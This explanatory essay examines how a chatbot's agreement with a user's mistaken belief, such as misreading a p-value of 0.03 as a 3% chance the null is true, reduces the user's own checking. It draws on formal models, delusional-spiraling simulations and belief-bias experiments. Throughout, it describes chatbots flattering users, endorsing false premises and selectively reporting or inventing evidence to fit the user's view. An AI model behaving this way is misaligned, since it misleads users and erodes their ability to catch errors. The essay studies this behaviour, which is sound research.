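# How an AI's agreement with a user's mistaken belief reduces the user's own checking

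## The claim and the terms it needs

People often include the answer they expect when they ask an AI chatbot a question. Many say they look further only when the reply contradicts that answer. The language models behind chatbots also have a well-documented tendency to agree with the user, so when the user is wrong and the chatbot agrees, nothing prompts the user to check. Psychologists, computer scientists and public administration researchers have studied parts of this problem, mostly under other names.

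### A question about a p-value

Suppose someone reads a study of a sleep remedy that reports a p-value of 0.03. The null hypothesis is that the remedy does nothing, and the reader believes the p-value means this hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true. Before putting this into a report for work, the reader asks a chatbot to confirm it.

The belief is wrong, and it is a very ordinary mistake. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, put it first in a list of 25 misinterpretations. The correct definition runs the other way round. For Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, which they published for the American Statistical Association, a p-value is, informally, the probability under a specified statistical model of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. In the sleep study, that model includes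 the assumption that the remedy does nothing. A calculation that starts by assuming the null hypothesis can't also return the probability that the assumption is true. (Most people with measles have a fever; most people with a fever do not have measles.)

How far the 3% is from the true chance that the remedy does nothing depends partly on how plausible the remedy was before the study, but a rough minimum for that chance can be calculated. Colquhoun (2019), in *A response to critiques of ‘The reproducibility of research’*, discusses Benjamin and Berger's formula, in which a p-value multiplies the odds of a real effect by at most 1/(−e·p·ln p), where e is the base of natural logarithms. For p = 0.03 that is about 3.5, so someone who began at even odds should still give the null hypothesis a probability of at least 1/(1 + 3.5), or about 22%. To get down to 3% by the same formula, they would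 have to have been about 90% sure that the remedy worked before seeing any data. Statisticians disagree about whether even odds are a fair starting point, but they agree on the definition of a p-value.

If the chatbot corrects a user who expected agreement, the user knows that one of them is mistaken. That gives the user a reason to open a textbook or the American Statistical Association's statement on p-values, whose second principle directly rules out the 3% reading. Checking takes a couple of minutes.

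If the chatbot agrees instead, the statement is still as easy to find and the report for work matters as much. But the user has the answer they expected, and people normally stop looking at that point, so they put the 3% in the report.

Looking things up only after a chatbot disagrees is a reasonable habit. Someone who looked up every answer would have little use for a chatbot, and a disagreement is an easy way to notice an error by either the user or the chatbot. When the user is right and the chatbot agrees, skipping the check does no harm. The habit fails when both are wrong in the same way, which happens more often with a chatbot whose answers lean towards the user's view than with one whose mistakes are unrelated to the user's.

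### Four steps

The claim that agreement reduces checking is really four claims:

1. Users check an answer more often when it contradicts them than when it agrees with them.
2. AI models often endorse their users' mistakes.
3. The endorsement removes a check that would otherwise have happened.
4. The user ends up more confident and still wrong.

Step 1 is about people, and it could be true without mattering much. If 4% of users checked after a contradiction and 2% after agreement, contradiction would double the rate of checking, but nearly everyone would still leave their belief unchecked. Researchers can test step 2 without human participants because it is about models.

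Step 3 is harder because "would otherwise have happened" could refer to more than one comparison. If 100 people hold the p-value belief, then, with invented numbers, 40 might look it up after a chatbot corrected them, 10 after it agreed with them, and 15 if they had never asked one. Agreement then leads to 30 fewer checks than a correction would, and 5 fewer than not asking. The larger difference matters to whoever trains the model, since it compares a bad answer with a good one. Users can judge from the smaller difference whether they would have done better not to ask. If only 10 would have looked it up without a chatbot, agreement causes no loss of checking by that second measure, although step 1 still holds.

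Step 4 combines two outcomes, staying wrong and growing more confident. A user who doesn't check after the chatbot agrees will almost inevitably stay wrong, but may be no more confident than before. Confidence could also rise without any reduction in checking, because agreement from a source that sounds knowledgeable feels like evidence. An experiment that finds raised confidence therefore hasn't shown that users checked less.

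A correction gives the user the right answer as well as a reason to check. Of the 60 people in the invented example who look nothing up after a correction, some will believe the chatbot and end up right. When the chatbot agrees with a mistaken belief, the user gets neither the answer nor the reason to check. A study that measures only whether people end up with the right answer can't separate the effects of these two losses.

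### Terms for what the user does

A *check* is any step a user takes to test an answer independently of the AI that gave it, such as opening a source, redoing a calculation or asking someone else. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure does not count, nor does comparing the answer with what one already believes. The second exclusion makes this definition narrower than some. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025), for example, defines verification as checking accuracy through external sources or domain knowledge. Relying on domain knowledge is reasonable for an expert, but the p-value user's domain knowledge is the mistaken belief itself, so comparing the chatbot's agreement with it would not reveal the error.

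*Selective checking* is the habit of checking an answer when it conflicts with what one expected and accepting it otherwise. One respondent to Ryser and colleagues described verifying answers only if they "seem wrong or unclear". The user's expectation is their *first judgement*, the belief or answer they hold before seeing the AI's. It can be tentative, and the user can imply it without stating it outright, as in "that's 3%, isn't it?"

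*Overreliance* means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. It is easy to spot when someone gives up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. The p-value user also overrelies on the AI, but their answer is 3% both before and after the conversation, so comparing the two answers would suggest that the chatbot had no influence. To find any, one would have to look at the user's confidence or at which pages the user opened.

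### Terms for what the model does

A chatbot's prompt usually contains the user's first judgement, and the chatbot's answer can depend on it. *Independence* is the degree to which the AI's answer would have been the same had the user held a different view. One could estimate it for the p-value question by asking in three separate conversations, once neutrally, once with the 3% belief offered as the user's own and once with the correct definition offered as the user's own, and comparing the replies. Independence differs from accuracy, since a broken calculator's wrong answers still don't depend on what its user believes.

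*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to fit its answer to the user's stated or implied view at the expense of accuracy. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) define factual sycophancy in measurable terms, as a shift in the model's answer towards a mistaken belief that the user offers without support, compared with the answer the model would otherwise give. If the user does offer support, such as a page of a textbook, changing the answer may be the right response.

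Other researchers use "sycophancy" much more broadly. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found the word applied to flattery and emotional validation as well as to agreement about facts. Flattery may well affect how much a user trusts a chatbot, but calling a question about p-values thoughtful does not by itself endorse the 3% figure.

*Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) objects to the word "sycophancy" because a sycophant is a person seeking advantage from someone important, whereas a language model has no interests to advance. That objection to the word seems fair, but it doesn't affect the definition, which describes a pattern in a model's answers and leaves out motives, as Ye and colleagues also do. Shapira and colleagues argue that even the usual description of the behavior as approval-seeking puts too much emphasis on the user,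 and that the underlying fault is giving a bare assertion more weight than its evidence deserves.

*False confirmation* is a single event in which an AI agrees with a user's mistaken first judgement, for whatever reason. Sycophancy, by contrast, is a tendency of a model, and can be detected only across many answers or by comparing answers with those the model would have given someone else.

### Automation bias and confirmation bias

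Two older ideas from psychology seem to explain why the user accepts the chatbot's agreement. *Automation bias* is relying on an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. In a 1998 definition that later work often quotes, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues called it a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Confirmation bias* is seeking, trusting or giving more weight to information that fits what one already believes. It need not come from a wish to be right. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, trace much of it to a positive test strategy, in which people look for what they would expect to find if their idea were true. This strategy is often sensible and misleads only in some environments.

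When an AI agrees with the user, automation bias and confirmation bias both predict that the user will accept its answer. When the AI disagrees, automation bias predicts that the user will give way, and confirmation bias predicts that the user will resist. Researchers therefore can't tell which bias is at work from an experiment in which the AI always agrees, however many people accept the answer. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, designed an experiment with police officers around this difference in predictions.

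Neither prediction includes a check, which is a problem for step 1. If only automation bias were at work, the corrected user would replace the 3% with the right definition without opening anything, and a false yes would deprive that user of a correction but not of a check. If only confirmation bias were at work, the corrected user would dismiss the chatbot's answer, or would look for a page that supports the 3% and stop on finding one. (Finding one would not be hard. Greenland and colleagues write that misinterpretations of this sort "dominate much of the scientific literature".) Selective checking requires a user who takes the disagreement seriously enough to look but doesn't simply accept the chatbot's answer. Presumably real users do some of each, and the claim about lost checks depends on how many fall between the two biases.

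### Three routes to the same wrong yes

A chatbot can arrive at a false confirmation of the 3% in at least three ways.

The model may have learned the same misconception, because much of the human-written text it was trained on explains p-values incorrectly. It would then give the false 3% reading to anyone, whatever they believed, including someone who asked neutrally what a p-value of 0.03 means.

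The model may instead agree with a user who has just stated the 3% reading, even though it gives the correct definition when asked neutrally. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) isolates this case by keeping only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. In the paper's example, a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model agrees.

The remaining route involves no explicit agreement. Suppose the user never asks whether the 3% is right, but asks how to explain to a manager that there is only a 3% chance the remedy does nothing. The chatbot supplies two polished sentences without correcting the figure. Linguists call an assumption built into an utterance this way a presupposition. *Let's CONFER* (2025) describes how listeners accommodate a presupposition by adjusting what they take as background so that the presupposed fact counts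 as true. Between people, this mostly keeps conversation moving. When a chatbot does it, the error goes uncorrected, and the user sees no explicit "yes" that might raise suspicion. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) calls this premise endorsement.

Yielding and premise endorsement are sycophancy, but sharing the misconception is not. Li and colleagues propose that sycophancy requires a cue from the user, a shift in the answer towards that cue, and a resulting loss of "epistemic integrity", which includes grounding in fact and scrutiny of premises. A model that would have answered 3% whatever the user said has not shifted, so it does not meet this rule. The cases can be hard to separate. A model that alternates between two definitions might favour whichever one the user mentions, and a model that lets a false premise stand may lack the right definition,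 in which case it shares the misconception.

The difference affects how to repair a model. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) argues that two models with the same sycophancy score may fail for entirely different reasons and need different fixes. Training a model to hold its ground against users would help when it yields to them, but when it shares the misconception, the same training might lead it to defend the 3% against a user who had the definition right.

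The user can't tell the three routes apart, because that takes a neutral version of the question and the user sees only the reply to the version they typed. In all three cases, the reply repeats the 3% fluently and without objection. Vennemeyer and colleagues note that sycophantic agreement can look identical to genuine agreement, so the reply may look the same as one given to a user whose belief was correct.

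## Formal models of what agreement is worth as evidence

A user who can't tell when a chatbot is wrong to agree can still ask how much weight to give its agreement. That depends on how often the chatbot agrees with users who are right and how often it agrees with users who are wrong. If the two rates are equal, its agreement is no evidence that the user is right, even if it answers neutral questions very accurately.

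### A yes-or-no question

The following model and its numbers are invented for illustration. Every question has a yes-or-no answer. The user's first judgement is right with probability p = 0.8. The answer the chatbot would give to a neutral question is right with probability q = 0.9, and its mistakes are independent of the user's. When that answer differs from the user's, the chatbot says it agrees anyway with probability s, so s measures sycophancy. The user checks only when the chatbot disagrees, and a check always finds the truth. Real checking is more complicated, though *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) describes users whose cue to verify was a "suspicious" result.

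In an example with 100 questions and an honest chatbot (s = 0), the user and the chatbot are both right on 72 questions and both wrong on 2. Only the user is wrong on 18, and only the chatbot is wrong on 8. The user checks all 26 questions on which they disagree, which reduces the user's mistakes from 20 to the 2 they share with the chatbot.

If the chatbot hides half of its disagreements (s = 0.5), it agrees with 9 of the 18 mistakes it would otherwise have exposed. Together with the 2 shared errors, that leaves 11 errors uncaught. In general, the share of answers that are uncaught errors is (1 − p)[(1 − q) + qs].

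| | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncaught errors, as a share of all answers | 2% | 11% | 20% |
| Answers the user checks | 26% | 13% | 0% |
| Chance the user is right, given agreement | 97% | 87% | 80% |
| Chance the user is wrong, given disagreement | 69% | 69% | (none occur) |

At s = 1 the user is exactly where they would have been with no chatbot and no checking.

The last two rows behave differently, and the odds form of Bayes' rule shows why. Before the user asks, the odds that they are right are 4 to 1. An honest chatbot agrees with 90% of right users and 10% of wrong ones, so its agreement multiplies those odds by 9, to 36 to 1. At s = 0.5, it agrees with 95% of right users and 55% of wrong ones, so the multiplier falls to about 1.7. Disagreement becomes rarer but remains equally strong evidence, because sycophancy removes the same fraction of justified and unjustified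 disagreements.

To make up for this, the user would have to check most of the agreements too. At s = 0.5 there are 87 agreements per 100 questions, 11 of them wrong, and the user can't tell which. To get back to 2 uncaught errors, the user has to check about 82% of the agreements as well as all 13 disagreements. This is about 84% of all answers, compared with the 26% that used to be enough.

Whether to skip a check also depends on how much time a mistake wastes. Suppose a check takes two minutes and an uncaught mistake wastes an hour. After an honest chatbot agrees, the user has a 2.7% chance of being wrong, so skipping the check loses 1.6 minutes on average, less than the check would take. If the chatbot hides half its disagreements (s = 0.5), the chance rises to 12.6% and skipping loses 7.6 minutes, so the user should check every answer. Checking only when the chatbot disagrees stops being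 worthwhile once it hides about 3% of its disagreements. If a mistake wasted only twenty minutes, selective checking would remain worthwhile until the chatbot hid about 35%.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a more general account of misplaced trust. A worker reviews AI drafts and decides how long to spend looking for errors, each of which takes κ minutes on average to find. If the worker underestimates the AI's error rate by a factor of m, but still checks a little, m times as many errors get through. The worker finishes sooner but loses κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes overall, counting the later cost of the errors. Someone who takes the half-sycophantic chatbot for an honest one underestimates the error rate after agreement by a factor of 4.7. With the values in Lijo's example (κ is five minutes and an error costs ten hours), that person spends about 8 fewer minutes checking each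 answer but loses about 11 minutes overall. Lijo tested the prediction only on an AI reviewer, which did become faster and worse when told that the drafts were more reliable than they were.

### When the user and the chatbot make the same mistakes

The model so far assumes that the user and the chatbot make errors independently, but the p-value example gives a reason to doubt that. Suppose the chatbot is honest but repeats a wrong user's mistake 40% of the time because both picked up the same misconception. Then 8% of all answers are uncaught errors, even without sycophancy. A chatbot with independent errors would let through as many if it hid a third of its disagreements.

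This can happen without the chatbot being any less accurate. It could still answer 90 of 100 questions correctly, with 8 of its 10 mistakes on questions the user also gets wrong. It would then disagree with the user on only 14 questions, and the user would be wrong on 12 of them. Someone who looked only at those disagreements would think it an excellent adviser, but it would miss four times as many of the user's mistakes as an equally accurate chatbot whose errors were independent of the user's.

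Selective checking is therefore sensible when an adviser is independent, but an adviser's accuracy is a poor guide to its independence. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) make this argument in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* about hospitals, where a language model may serve as a second reader of a clinician's diagnosis. They want each hospital to count how often the clinician and the model are wrong on the same case before it adopts the model. In their hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases, the clinician errs on 9.5% and the model on 7.5%, so both would be wrong on 0.71% if their errors were independent. Both are actually wrong on 1.5%, about twice that, so the hospital can't count on independence.

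Their proposal also separates errors that two parties would share anyway from errors they share because one saw the other's answer first. They cite a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which the order of answering mattered. In 58 sampled cases, the model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% when it answered first. Some of that repetition may have been reasonable, since a clinician's list is informative. But the model's answer was plainly not independent when it answered second, regardless of what an audit of the answers it gave first would have found.

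Outside medicine, the overlap between people's mistakes and language models' mistakes probably varies a lot by subject. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that models and people had trouble with similar everyday reasoning problems, and that models' answers often matched people's about as closely as people's matched each other's. Asking a second chatbot is also a weaker check than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so they may not be better checks on one another.

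Those questions also show where the yes-or-no model understates the value of agreement as evidence, since two mistaken parties always agree when there are only two possible answers. If there were three wrong options and mistakes were spread evenly over them, independent errors would coincide a third as often, and agreement with an honest chatbot would be stronger evidence than the 97% figure suggests. The improvement is small for a popular misconception, because most mistakes land on the same wrong answer.

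Independence can conflict with accuracy. Suppose the user is an expert who is right 95% of the time. When the expert and the chatbot disagree, the expert is right in about 68% of cases, so a chatbot that took this into account to give the most likely answer would always side with the expert. Its accuracy would rise from 90% to 95%, but its agreement would be worthless as a second opinion. Shapira and colleagues want models to keep this kind of warranted updating, and they warn that training against sycophancy may damage it because the two behaviors share some internal components. That's a fair concern if the user wants the best single answer, but a user who wants to know whether they have made a mistake needs the answer the chatbot would have given without seeing theirs.

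### When the chatbot supplies the evidence

When chatbots agree with a user, they usually give reasons and examples, which the user might reasonably treat as evidence. Batista and Griffiths derive what happens when a chatbot draws its examples from the user's hypothesis instead of from the world.

Write d₀ for what the user has seen so far and p(h | d₀) for the user's belief in a hypothesis h. The user names one hypothesis, h\*, choosing each with a probability equal to their belief in it. The chatbot replies with an example d₁ drawn from p(d | h\*), that is, from the examples one would expect if h\* were true. The user takes d₁ for a fair sample of the world and applies Bayes' rule:

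p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / Σ p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀)

The average of this over everything the chatbot might say weights each d₁ by its probability, Σ p(d₁ | h\*) p(h\* | d₀), summed over the hypotheses the user might name. This weight equals the denominator above, so the two cancel and leave p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀). Summed over all possible examples, that gives p(h | d₀), so on average the user's belief after the conversation equals their belief before it.

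Each user still grows surer even though the average belief across users doesn't change, as an invented example shows. Suppose many users each think hypothesis A is 60% likely and hypothesis B 40% likely. An A-example turns up 80% of the time if A is true and 20% of the time if B is true, and a B-example turns up the rest of the time. In each conversation the user names A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and the chatbot gives an example drawn as if the named hypothesis were true. As a result, 56% of users get A-examples and move to 86% for A, while the other 44% get B-examples and move to 73% for B. Average belief in A is still 60%, but the average user's confidence in whichever hypothesis they favour has risen from 60% to about 80%.

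That calculation doesn't depend on whether A or B is correct, so the result is the same either way. If the chatbot had instead drawn fair examples from a world where A was true, average belief in A would have risen to 74%. After enough rounds with the obliging chatbot, about 60% of users become nearly certain of A and 40% nearly certain of B.

The result about the average depends on users sometimes voicing the view they think less likely. If everyone in the example instead names the view they favour, A, the chatbot draws all its examples from A, and average belief in A rises to 74% even if A is false. Someone who types "that's 3%, isn't it?" is presumably closer to a user who always names the view they favour. When Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on people, those who used a standard chatbot became more confident but were seldom right.

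### Delusional spiraling

Batista and Griffiths's chatbot always works from the user's hypothesis. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, vary the amount of sycophancy and simulate long conversations. They use "delusional spiraling" to mean becoming dangerously sure of outlandish beliefs through extended chatbot use. One of their cases is an accountant who started by using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe.

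In their model the user is unsure about a single fact, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts at even odds. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, picking each side with a probability equal to her current belief in it.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of data, each of which points towards the truth with probability 3/5.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π it reports whatever best supports the opinion the user just voiced, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully.
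4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, believing the chatbot to be impartial.

A conversation lasts 100 rounds and counts as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood. Each report multiplies or divides the user's odds on the falsehood by 1.5, so reaching 99% takes 12 more reports for it than against it. An impartial chatbot almost never produces such an imbalance by chance. In 10,000 simulated conversations at each level of π, the rate of spirals was already significantly higher at π = 0.1, and it reached one half at π = 1. At π = 1, no real data reach the user, and her first opinion decides which side she ends up on. A chatbot that made up claims at random, without regard to the user's opinion, also caused spirals, but fewer at every level. The spirals therefore come partly from the match between the claims and the user's opinion, and not only from the claims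 being false.

Chandra and colleagues then restrict the chatbot to true facts but let it choose which one to mention. This lowers the rate of spirals, but the rate still rises with π, again significantly from 0.1, because the chatbot can select facts that favor the falsehood. In their settings, each fact supports the false belief 40% of the time. When a user voices that belief, a fully sycophantic chatbot choosing between two facts can support it in 64% of rounds. With ten facts to choose from, it could do so in more than 99%.

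The user in this model never consults another source, and allowing selective checking would change the results. In the two-fact version, both facts contradict the false belief in 36% of rounds, so a chatbot limited to true facts has to report one of them. A user who checked after every unwelcome fact would first do so within about three rounds on average. A fully sycophantic chatbot that can invent claims, or that has ten true facts to pick from, would almost never prompt a check. A rule against false statements therefore helps a selective checker a good deal when the chatbot has few facts to choose from, but not much when it has many. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) includes sources in a related model, where the user's opinion can settle into either of two states, one of them delusional. Which state it settles into depends partly on the genuineness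 of the sources.

These simulations show that a mechanism can work, not that it dominates in ordinary use. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a range of decision tasks and a chatbot that raised 63% more arguments for a user's initial leaning than against it. The conversations still moved choices away from those leanings on average, the opposite of what most of the 249 researchers they surveyed had predicted. The yes-or-no model suggests a possible explanation. If more than a third of the chatbot's arguments go against the user, those arguments still count as evidence, and they may be ones the user hadn't thought of. The formal models apply best where a chatbot leaves out nearly everything unwelcome, as it does when it confirms the 3% reading of a p-value in two sentences.

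### Why an adviser might learn to agree

All of these models take the sycophancy as given. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, traced it to the way firms judge their workers. As the blog post *Why Yes Men* explains the model, a boss has a rough estimate of some quantity, and an employee can work to get a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true value, the boss can reward effort only by how close the employee's estimate comes to the boss's own. This gives the employee a reason to find out what the boss thinks. The more the employee knows about the boss's view, the less informative the report is about the world. Prendergast concludes that firms may do better to give up such incentives so that their workers stay honest.

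The blog post objects that a boss in this position should hide their own estimate until the employee reports, but the bosses of real yes-men tend to announce theirs. A chatbot user who puts the expected answer in the question does the same. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute the conclusion itself, arguing that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. The parallel with training a chatbot on people's ratings is close, because a rater who doesn't look anything up can only compare the answer with what they already believe, but it fails where the rater has an answer key.

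In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) reach a similar result for newspapers, using a model that doesn't involve a contract. A reader who doesn't know how good a source is will rationally think better of it when it reports what the reader expected. Sources that want a reputation for quality therefore slant their reports towards their readers' beliefs, which can leave everyone worse off.

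An example with invented numbers shows how much agreement can change a user's trust in a chatbot. A user who is right 80% of the time gives even odds that a new chatbot is good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right half the time). A good chatbot that answers honestly agrees with this user 74% of the time and a useless one 50%, so an agreement raises the chance that the chatbot is good to 60%, and a disagreement lowers it to 34%. Neither change is a reasoning error. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that sycophancy did raise people's trust in the AI, though the study was about endorsing people's conduct more than facts.

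Gentzkow and Shapiro's model predicts less slant when readers get independent evidence about the truth. A check provides such evidence, but a selective checker gets it only after a disagreement. In the same example, the chatbot's standing rises to 64% if a check proves its answer right and falls to 17% if a check proves it wrong. A good chatbot that voices its disagreements is right in 69% of them, so its standing averages about 50%. If it says yes instead, it keeps a standing of 60%, because nobody checks. If the user checked agreements as well, saying yes in those cases would leave it at 31%, and the chatbot would do better by being honest. So selective checking also rewards the chatbot for hiding its disagreements, which leaves the user's mistakes unchecked.

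### Can an informed user discount agreement?

People could learn that chatbots flatter and give less weight to their agreement. Chandra and colleagues test this objection in its most favourable form by modelling an informed user who knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its reports, but not how often it behaves sycophantically (π). She estimates π and the fact about the world together as the conversation goes on.

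A user who knows the chatbot may be sycophantic does much better than the naive user at every level of sycophancy. But her rate of catastrophic spirals rises significantly above the impartial baseline when π, the level of sycophancy, is between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that, the sycophancy becomes easy to spot and the rate falls again. She is in more danger from a chatbot that may report only true facts than from one that invents them, probably because selective reporting is harder to detect than invention. Chandra and colleagues compare her situation to "Bayesian persuasion", the economic result that a prosecutor can raise a judge's conviction rate even when the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. An investigation designed to implicate every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones gets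 60% of all defendants convicted. The judge knows that half of those convicted are innocent but has no better way to decide.

The very high rates occur for the naive user, who fits the phrase "even in ideal Bayesians" in the paper's title only in her arithmetic, because she is wrong about her source. An informed user, who has the right model of the source, will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one in 99 conversations if she starts at even odds, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she allows for. Chandra and colleagues describe some of the remaining increases as small, and point out that a small rate still affects many people when a billion use the product.

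Discounting therefore largely repairs confidence but doesn't restore the lost information. In the yes-or-no model, a user who knows that s = 0.5 will correctly feel 87% sure after a yes instead of 97%, but still won't know which 11 of the 87 agreements are mistaken. Similarly, in the simulations with high π, the informed user mostly stays near even odds, neither misled nor better informed. Knowing about sycophancy reduces mistakes only if it leads the user to check more, and that brings back the 84%.

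A user who checks only disagreements can't learn s from experience. In 100 questions at s = 0.5, that user sees 87 agreements and 13 disagreements, and on checking the 13 finds that the chatbot was right in 9. A user who was right 91% of the time, talking to a perfectly honest chatbot that was right 96% of the time, would see the same record. The chatbot's agreement would then be correct 99.5% of the time, compared with 87% at s = 0.5. The user can't tell from the record which case applies, and most people would presumably find the more flattering one easier to believe.

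A warning from outside could fill the gap, but it may not last. In the model of *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a person told that an assistant errs at a certain rate starts out with that belief, and the warning loses force with practice if the errors never show up. For a selective checker, the errors hidden behind agreement never do. (Suspicion isn't always enough either. Chandra and colleagues note that the accountant and another user both came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy and kept spiraling.)

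A user could tell the two worlds apart fairly quickly by checking a few agreements at random. With 20 such checks, the user of the half-sycophantic chatbot has a 93% chance of finding at least one mistake, against about 9% in the flattering world. Proving that a chatbot's agreement is safe to rely on takes longer. By the standard statistical rule that Lijo uses, a user needs about 90 checked agreements in a row without an error to be 95% confident that agreement is wrong less than once in thirty times.

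## Experiments on human reasoning and advice without AI

An assumption of the yes-or-no model was that users check after a disagreement but not after an agreement. Psychologists studied something close to that habit decades before chatbots existed. Their experiments ranged from logic puzzles to advice about counting dots, and only some gave people a way to check.

### Arguments with believable conclusions

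Suppose that no addictive things are cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which few people believe. It doesn't follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, which nearly everyone believes. (If expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things in the world, both premises could be true and that conclusion would be false.)

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave students arguments of this kind, mostly inside short articles on topics such as smoking or police dogs. The students had to assume everything in the article was true and say whether the conclusion followed. The table gives the percentage of arguments they accepted.

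| | Experiment 1 (24 people) | Experiment 2 (64 people) | Experiment 3 (32 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

People accepted most of the invalid arguments that had believable conclusions, even in Experiment 3, where the instructions stated twice that they should say yes only if the conclusion followed. They accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones by 38 to 49 percentage points when the conclusion was unbelievable, but by only 0 to 24 points when it was believable.

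One explanation Evans and colleagues considered is that people simply accept a conclusion they agree with, and are more likely to examine the logic when they disagree. They compared this with a 1979 study by Lord, Lepper and Ross, in which people criticized the methods of research that contradicted their views and accepted research that supported them at face value. This explanation later became known as selective scrutiny. In the strict version that Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, people look at the conclusion first and reason about the argument only if they find the conclusion unbelievable. This is very close to selective checking, where the check is working through the logic.

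The strict version fits only Experiment 1, where validity made no difference to how often people accepted believable conclusions. In the other two experiments, validity made a difference of at least 20 points.

Evans and colleagues also had more direct evidence from participants who thought aloud while solving the problems. These participants referred to a premise on about 56% of the problems with unbelievable conclusions and 53% of those with believable ones, a much smaller difference than would be expected if selective scrutiny explained the results. Even among people who reasoned from the premises to the conclusion, 54% sided with belief when an invalid conclusion was believable, and 30% did so when a valid one was unbelievable.

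Evans and colleagues therefore preferred other explanations. One, which Newstead and colleagues call misinterpreted necessity, is that people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow. The premises about cigarettes don't contradict the claim that some addictive things are not cigarettes, so someone who has read them carefully may still feel free to rely on their beliefs. Another is that the test materials were unbalanced. On a seven-point scale, other students had rated the believable statements near the top but the unbelievable ones only about a point below the middle, so belief may have influenced people more towards accepting conclusions than towards rejecting them.

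Response times are another problem for the strict version. If people skipped the logic whenever they believed the conclusion, they would be quick on both kinds of believable problem and slow on both kinds of unbelievable one. Problems on which belief and logic conflict would take as long on average as problems on which they agree, since each group contains one quick kind and one slow kind. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, found that their 157 participants were slower and less accurate when belief and logic conflicted. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* argues from the time people spend inspecting problems that they assess belief and logic in parallel, notice when the two conflict and need time to resolve the conflict.

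If that is right, people sometimes sense a problem with an argument even when they like its conclusion. I don't expect this to help the p-value user much. A syllogism gives the reader everything needed to find the mistake, but when a chatbot endorses the 3% reading in two sentences, the user may see nothing on the screen that conflicts with it and would have to look elsewhere.

People show a similar asymmetry with political arguments. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) had people read arguments about affirmative action and gun control. Participants argued against the ones they opposed and uncritically accepted those that supported their views. Edwards and Smith (1996) had already described it as widely accepted that prior beliefs affect how closely people scrutinize information. But arguing back doesn't necessarily involve checking, since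 someone who believes the 3% reading could raise several objections to the correct definition entirely from memory.

### An unwelcome test result

An experiment by Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) came closer to everyday checking. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes the psychologist Dan Gilbert's account of it. People were told they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some believed that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed color.

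Everyone saw the same thing, but it was good news for some and bad news for others. Ditto and Lopez found that people who got bad news waited much longer before accepting the result and were more likely to retest it.

The longer wait might come mostly from expectation rather than wishful thinking. Most people presumably believe they are healthy before the test. If green means healthy, they expect the strip to turn green, and may think an unchanged strip is just slow. If green means ill, they expect no change and have no reason to keep watching. This explanation is more relevant to the p-value user, who expects the answer to be 3% but may not care much whether it is.

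Another of Ditto and Lopez's experiments is harder to explain by expectation alone. In Gilbert's account, people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards that each gave one piece of information, and they could stop once they reached a firm conclusion. The information was damning, and people who disliked the student soon stopped, while people who liked the student kept turning over cards in search of something better.

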